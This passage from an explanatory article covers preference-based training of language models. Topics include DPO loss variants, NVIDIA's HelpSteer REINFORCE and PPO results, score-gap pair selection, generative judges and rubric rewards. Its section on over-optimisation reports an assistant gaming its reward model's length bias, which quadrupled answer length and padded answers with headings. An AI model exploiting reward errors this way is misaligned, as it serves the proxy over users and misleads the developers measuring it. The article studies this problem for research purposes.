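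The loss would be the same if B became half as likely and A an eightieth as likely, because it depends only on how B's likelihood changes relative to A's. DPO therefore doesn't take into account whether the preferred response was any good. It treats a pair scored 5 and 4 the same as a pair scored 2 and 1, although NVIDIA's anchor for a 2 describes a response that mostly misses what the user wanted.

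The margin and scaled losses described earlier let DPO use the strength of a preference. The table shows how strongly each label pushes the two implicit rewards apart at the start of training, when their difference is 0.

| Rater's label | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Better | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Much better | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |

The scaled loss gives "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better", while the margin loss initially gives it only 1.3 times the weight. In a reward model, that ratio grows as the differences in reward approach the margins, but in DPO it may barely change. NVIDIA's best margin run used a β of 0.001, so a difference of 1 in implicit reward would require the ratio of the two responses' probabilities to change by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. The differences in implicit reward probably never got near the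 margins, in which case margin DPO gave the assistant little information about the strength of each preference.

### Training against a reward model

In reinforcement learning, preference strength affects the assistant only through the reward model. If "much better" labels trained the reward model to give two kinds of response very different scores, training pushes the assistant strongly towards the higher-scoring kind.

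The absolute level of the reward has little effect on the assistant's training. REINFORCE, the method described earlier, compares each reward with the average of the others, so rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same effect as rewards of 12.0, 11.0, 10.5 and 10.5. Even when a regression reward model correctly gives four poor responses a 1 each, those rewards don't make the assistant more or less likely to produce any of them.

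The size of the gaps still matters in REINFORCE, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model stays fixed. Doubling every reward therefore halves the penalty's relative weight. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative, usually also divides by the spread of the rewards for each prompt, which removes their scale and leaves only the relative sizes of the gaps.

### NVIDIA's tests of strength labels

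Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of training on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They ran DPO with plain, margin and scaled losses, then ran REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), two reinforcement learning methods, with their best reward model. Unlike REINFORCE, which compares responses with each other, PPO compares them with the predictions of an extra model.

Arena Hard has 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, more than half of them related to coding. GPT-4-Turbo compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score reflects how often the new answer wins. AlpacaEval works similarly on simpler prompts and corrects for answer length. The lengths in the table come from a third test, MT Bench.

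| Training | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Mean length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.7 | 38.1 | 1,729 |
| Plain DPO | 52.8 | 40.4 | 1,502 |
| Margin DPO | 52.6 | 41.1 | 1,497 |
| Scaled DPO | 52.9 | 41.0 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |

The three DPO versions scored within 0.3 points of each other on Arena Hard, where each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Wang and colleagues write that scaled DPO performs best and that this underlines the importance of preference strength. Scaled DPO came first on MT Bench, with 8.74 out of 10 against 8.66 for plain DPO, but they also used MT Bench to choose which saved models to report. On AlpacaEval, margin DPO was ahead by 0.1. Strength labels may add nothing to DPO, or they may add a point or two that these tests were too imprecise to detect.

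REINFORCE's score of 85.0 doesn't show that preference-strength labels help either. Its reward model was trained on those labels, but PPO used the same reward model and scored only 58.6, so the 26-point difference must come from the training method or its settings. Testing whether the labels help would require two REINFORCE runs that differ only in whether the reward model was trained on them, and NVIDIA didn't publish such a comparison.

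The closest substitute is a PPO run that used an older reward model trained only on scores. It reached 49.3 on Arena Hard. But that reward model also started from an older language model, and the run had one round of training instead of two, so the labels may not explain the difference.

All the DPO runs scored slightly below the starting model on Arena Hard but improved on the other two tests. One possible reason is that DPO learned from a fixed set of responses by other models, while PPO and REINFORCE trained on the assistant's own answers.

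A DPO comparison by Wang and colleagues gives clearer evidence about the labels. They replaced the raters' direct preferences with preferences computed from helpfulness score gaps, kept the plain loss, and searched the same range of settings. The Arena Hard score fell from 52.8 to 47.7 and the AlpacaEval score from 40.4 to 32.6. Direct comparisons therefore seem to have captured useful information that the score gaps did not. Some of the benefit may come from filtering, because NVIDIA had removed the pairs on which raters' preferences conflicted.

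An AI judge scored all three tests, and language model judges tend to favour long answers. This matters most for the REINFORCE result, because that assistant's answers were 27% longer than the starting model's. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra text is meaningful because the assistant also did well after AlpacaEval's length correction. But they acknowledge that GPT-4-Turbo may be too weak to judge answers from models better than itself.

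The assistant also changed little on tests with fixed answers. Its score rose from 82.2 to 82.4 on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and fell from 91.6 to 90.9 on GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. Its coding score on HumanEval rose from 80.5 to 83.5. Training with REINFORCE evidently led it to write answers that GPT-4-Turbo prefers without making it much more knowledgeable. Longer answers can still be better. Of the models NVIDIA compared, only the REINFORCE model correctly answered how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and it did so by writing out the letters one by one.

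### Which gaps make useful pairs

A developer can also use the scores to decide which pairs to train on. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AIR* with plain DPO, which ignores the size of the score gap once a pair is in the data. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rather than people, score the responses from 0 to 9. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant on pairs with small, moderate or large gaps and averaged its results on six benchmarks.

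| Score gap, on the 0-to-9 scale | Average result compared with gaps of 2 or 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 points lower |
| 2 or 3 | – |
| 4 or more | 5.42 points lower |

He et al. explain that pairs with small score gaps are noisy and that pairs with large gaps are too easy to teach a model much. The evidence against small gaps is fairly weak, since models trained on those pairs scored only 0.2 points lower on Arena Hard than models trained on pairs with moderate gaps. Models trained on pairs with large gaps scored 11.8 points lower.

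Pairs with large gaps may instead have done badly because they tend to contain worse responses. On this scale, a gap of 4 or more means that the rejected response scored 5 or less. In a separate test, the researchers kept the mix of gaps the same and varied the score of the preferred response. Pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or 9 did 9.35 points better on average than those whose preferred response scored 6 or less. DPO discards the absolute score, but the score is still useful for choosing the training pairs.

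When the researchers added their rules one at a time, the gap rule raised the average only from 42.15 to 42.60, and results got worse on two of the five benchmarks in that comparison. Requiring high scores then raised the average to 43.96. A later step kept only prompts for which five sampled responses had similar scores, with a variance of at most 1.5. This rule overlaps with the gap rule, because a prompt fails it if any two of the five responses are 4 points apart. The variance is then at least 1.6, which is its value when the other three scores are exactly halfway between those two.

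Which model wrote each response also mattered. Pairing the assistant's own responses with those of other models worked best when either could be the preferred one. When the preferred response always came from another model and the rejected one from the assistant, the average on three benchmarks fell from 29.39 to 15.88. DPO then always trained the assistant away from its own way of writing, regardless of the quality scores.

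These results don't transfer directly to human scores. A gap of 2 or 3 points covers 22% to 33% of a 0-to-9 scale, and one point covers 25% of a 1-to-5 scale. By that measure, the most useful human pairs would be one point apart, a gap at which many of NVIDIA's raters chose "slightly better". But people often reverse slight preferences when they judge a pair again, and Meta left its weaker preferences out of training for Llama 3. A language model that scores responses also makes different mistakes than people do, so the best gap may differ.

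He et al. also got results 1.98 points better when their model scored responses one at a time than when it scored two together, whereas direct comparison worked better in NVIDIA's human data. This is another reason to be careful about applying results from model judges to human raters, or the reverse.

### What happens when the reward is slightly wrong

Reward models make errors, and training an assistant against one favours the answers it overrates. Suppose the assistant can write 100 equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model overrates some and underrates others. Training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, and these are the ones the reward model overrates most. As a developer optimises harder, a larger share of the gain in reward comes from these errors.

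Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and training assistants against imperfect copies of it. For reinforcement learning, a later paper gives the relation as:

true reward gained = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. If, for illustration, a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gain rises and then falls to zero as d increases.

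| Distance from the starting model, d | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward gained | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0 |

The reward model's score can keep rising after true reward has peaked, so it doesn't show when true reward starts to fall. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't solve this problem either. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty raised the assistant's score from the imperfect reward model at a given distance, but did not measurably improve true reward.

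DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. The formula above comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which found that the formula also fits how often GPT-4 preferred answers from assistants trained with DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

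Fitting a reward model to a limited number of comparisons can be enough to cause over-optimisation, and *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyses a simplified case where this happens. If a response wins the only comparison it appears in, the plain loss keeps raising its reward, however narrow or lucky the win was. NVIDIA trains its Bradley-Terry models on each pair only once because further passes overfit.

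In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with REINFORCE against three reward models. The responses human raters preferred were 9% to 19% longer than those they rejected in the data for the general, science and coding reward model, and 4% longer in the data for the reward model trained on other languages.

| Reward model | Mean length on MT Bench, characters | Arena Hard |
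|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,828 | 62.4 |
| General, science and coding | 6,920 | 87.0 |
| Languages other than English | 1,830 | 69.8 |
| NVIDIA's 2024 reward model | 2,310 | 80.7 |

A modest preference for longer responses in the labels led to answers nearly four times as long, and headings rose from 0.7 per answer to 6.6. According to NVIDIA, the assistant exploited the preference well beyond the lengths in the training data. The assistant with the longest answers also trained for 430 steps, compared with 90 for the one whose answer length hardly changed, so it had more time to exploit the preference.

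In one example, a user asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music as letters. The starting model gives a tune and a short explanation. The assistant with the long answers adds an introduction to the notation, a commentary on the tune, a list of software and five tips for composers. It also calls the last note a whole note, though the tune's settings make it a half note.

NVIDIA argues that beginners may welcome the extra material and that users can skip what they don't need. The Arena Hard scores also rose, so we can't conclude that true quality fell. But the judge that gave the longest answers the highest score may be biased toward length, as the reward model is, and NVIDIA didn't ask people to compare the old and new answers.

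### AI judges that use the raters' scales

A person no longer has to fill in the rating form. NVIDIA's generative reward model reads a prompt and two responses, writes an analysis, and gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, using nearly the same anchors as the human raters. It then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (Response 1 is much better) to 6 (Response 2 is much better). Its instructions require it to prefer one response even if it gives both the same score.

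During training, the judge loses one point for each point of difference between its score for either response and the raters' score, and one for each step of difference between its ranking and theirs. It loses 100 points for breaking the output format. Suppose the raters score the responses 4 and 3 and rank the pair 3, meaning that Response 1 is slightly better. A judge that matches both scores loses one point whether it ranks the pair 2, which overstates the preference, or 4, which favors the wrong response.

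Other developers train judges on which response is preferred, but not on how strongly. *C2* (2026) gives its judge +1 for naming the preferred response and −1 otherwise, with separate rewards for following the format and for recognising whether a set of criteria is helpful or misleading. The judge therefore gets no penalty for overstating the preference, but gets the full penalty for naming the wrong response.

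The scores and rankings that NVIDIA's judge is trained on aren't independent. Under NVIDIA's guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters should base the strength of their preference on their helpfulness scores, a rule that its 2024 definitions don't include.

| Label | Permitted gap in helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0 to 1 |
| Better | 1 to 2 |
| Much better | 2 or more |

The ranges overlap, so a rater who scores two responses 4 and 3 can still choose between "slightly better" and "better". The strength label records that choice, and it also shows which response the rater preferred when the scores are equal. Agreement between the score gap and the strength label in this dataset partly reflects the instructions.

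Training NVIDIA's judge on the full dataset took 3,264 node-hours, compared with 30 for an ordinary reward model. NVIDIA suggests using such judges to evaluate small samples. Their accuracy depends on the model they are built from. A judge built from a model trained to reason reached 75.1% on JudgeBench, while one built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reached 53.4%, barely better than guessing.

### Where people still give the scores

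Developers need human ratings least for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and competitive programming. For other tasks, a language model can supply the score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares its own method with two that do this. In both, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10, and the rating is used as the reward. Only one of the two gives the model a reference answer to compare the response against.

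Many recent methods replace the overall score with a checklist, or rubric, written for each task. Suppose a rubric for the Berlin Wall question gives 3 points for the right date, 2 for the causes and 1 for clear writing. Answer B meets all three criteria and gets 6 points. Answer A has the wrong year but explains the causes clearly, so it gets 3 points, the same as an awkwardly worded answer that gives only the right date.

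*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers can turn rubric scores into pairwise preferences but can't recover the criteria from a preference. Adding up the points also loses information, as the two answers with 3 points show. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), Yazdani, Souri and colleagues instead give more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses the assistant is currently writing. Across four datasets, their method scored 1.7 points higher on average than GRPO with ordinary rubric totals, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hardest medical and science criteria.

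Rubrics may also discourage padding. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on prompts that each had about seven yes-or-no criteria, and a language model checked the responses against them. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while responses became 33% shorter. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model.

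Experts had written the criteria for those prompts, so the standard still came from human judgment. They could do this once per prompt, whereas a rater has to read every new response. A checklist works less well when nobody can list in advance what makes an answer good. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity and pace are hard to verify.

NVIDIA also noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having the strongest models. That is indirect evidence of human scoring, since the specialists may write answers or criteria instead. Cox's September 2026 report on Project Lily, whose contractors score ChatGPT's replies, is more direct.
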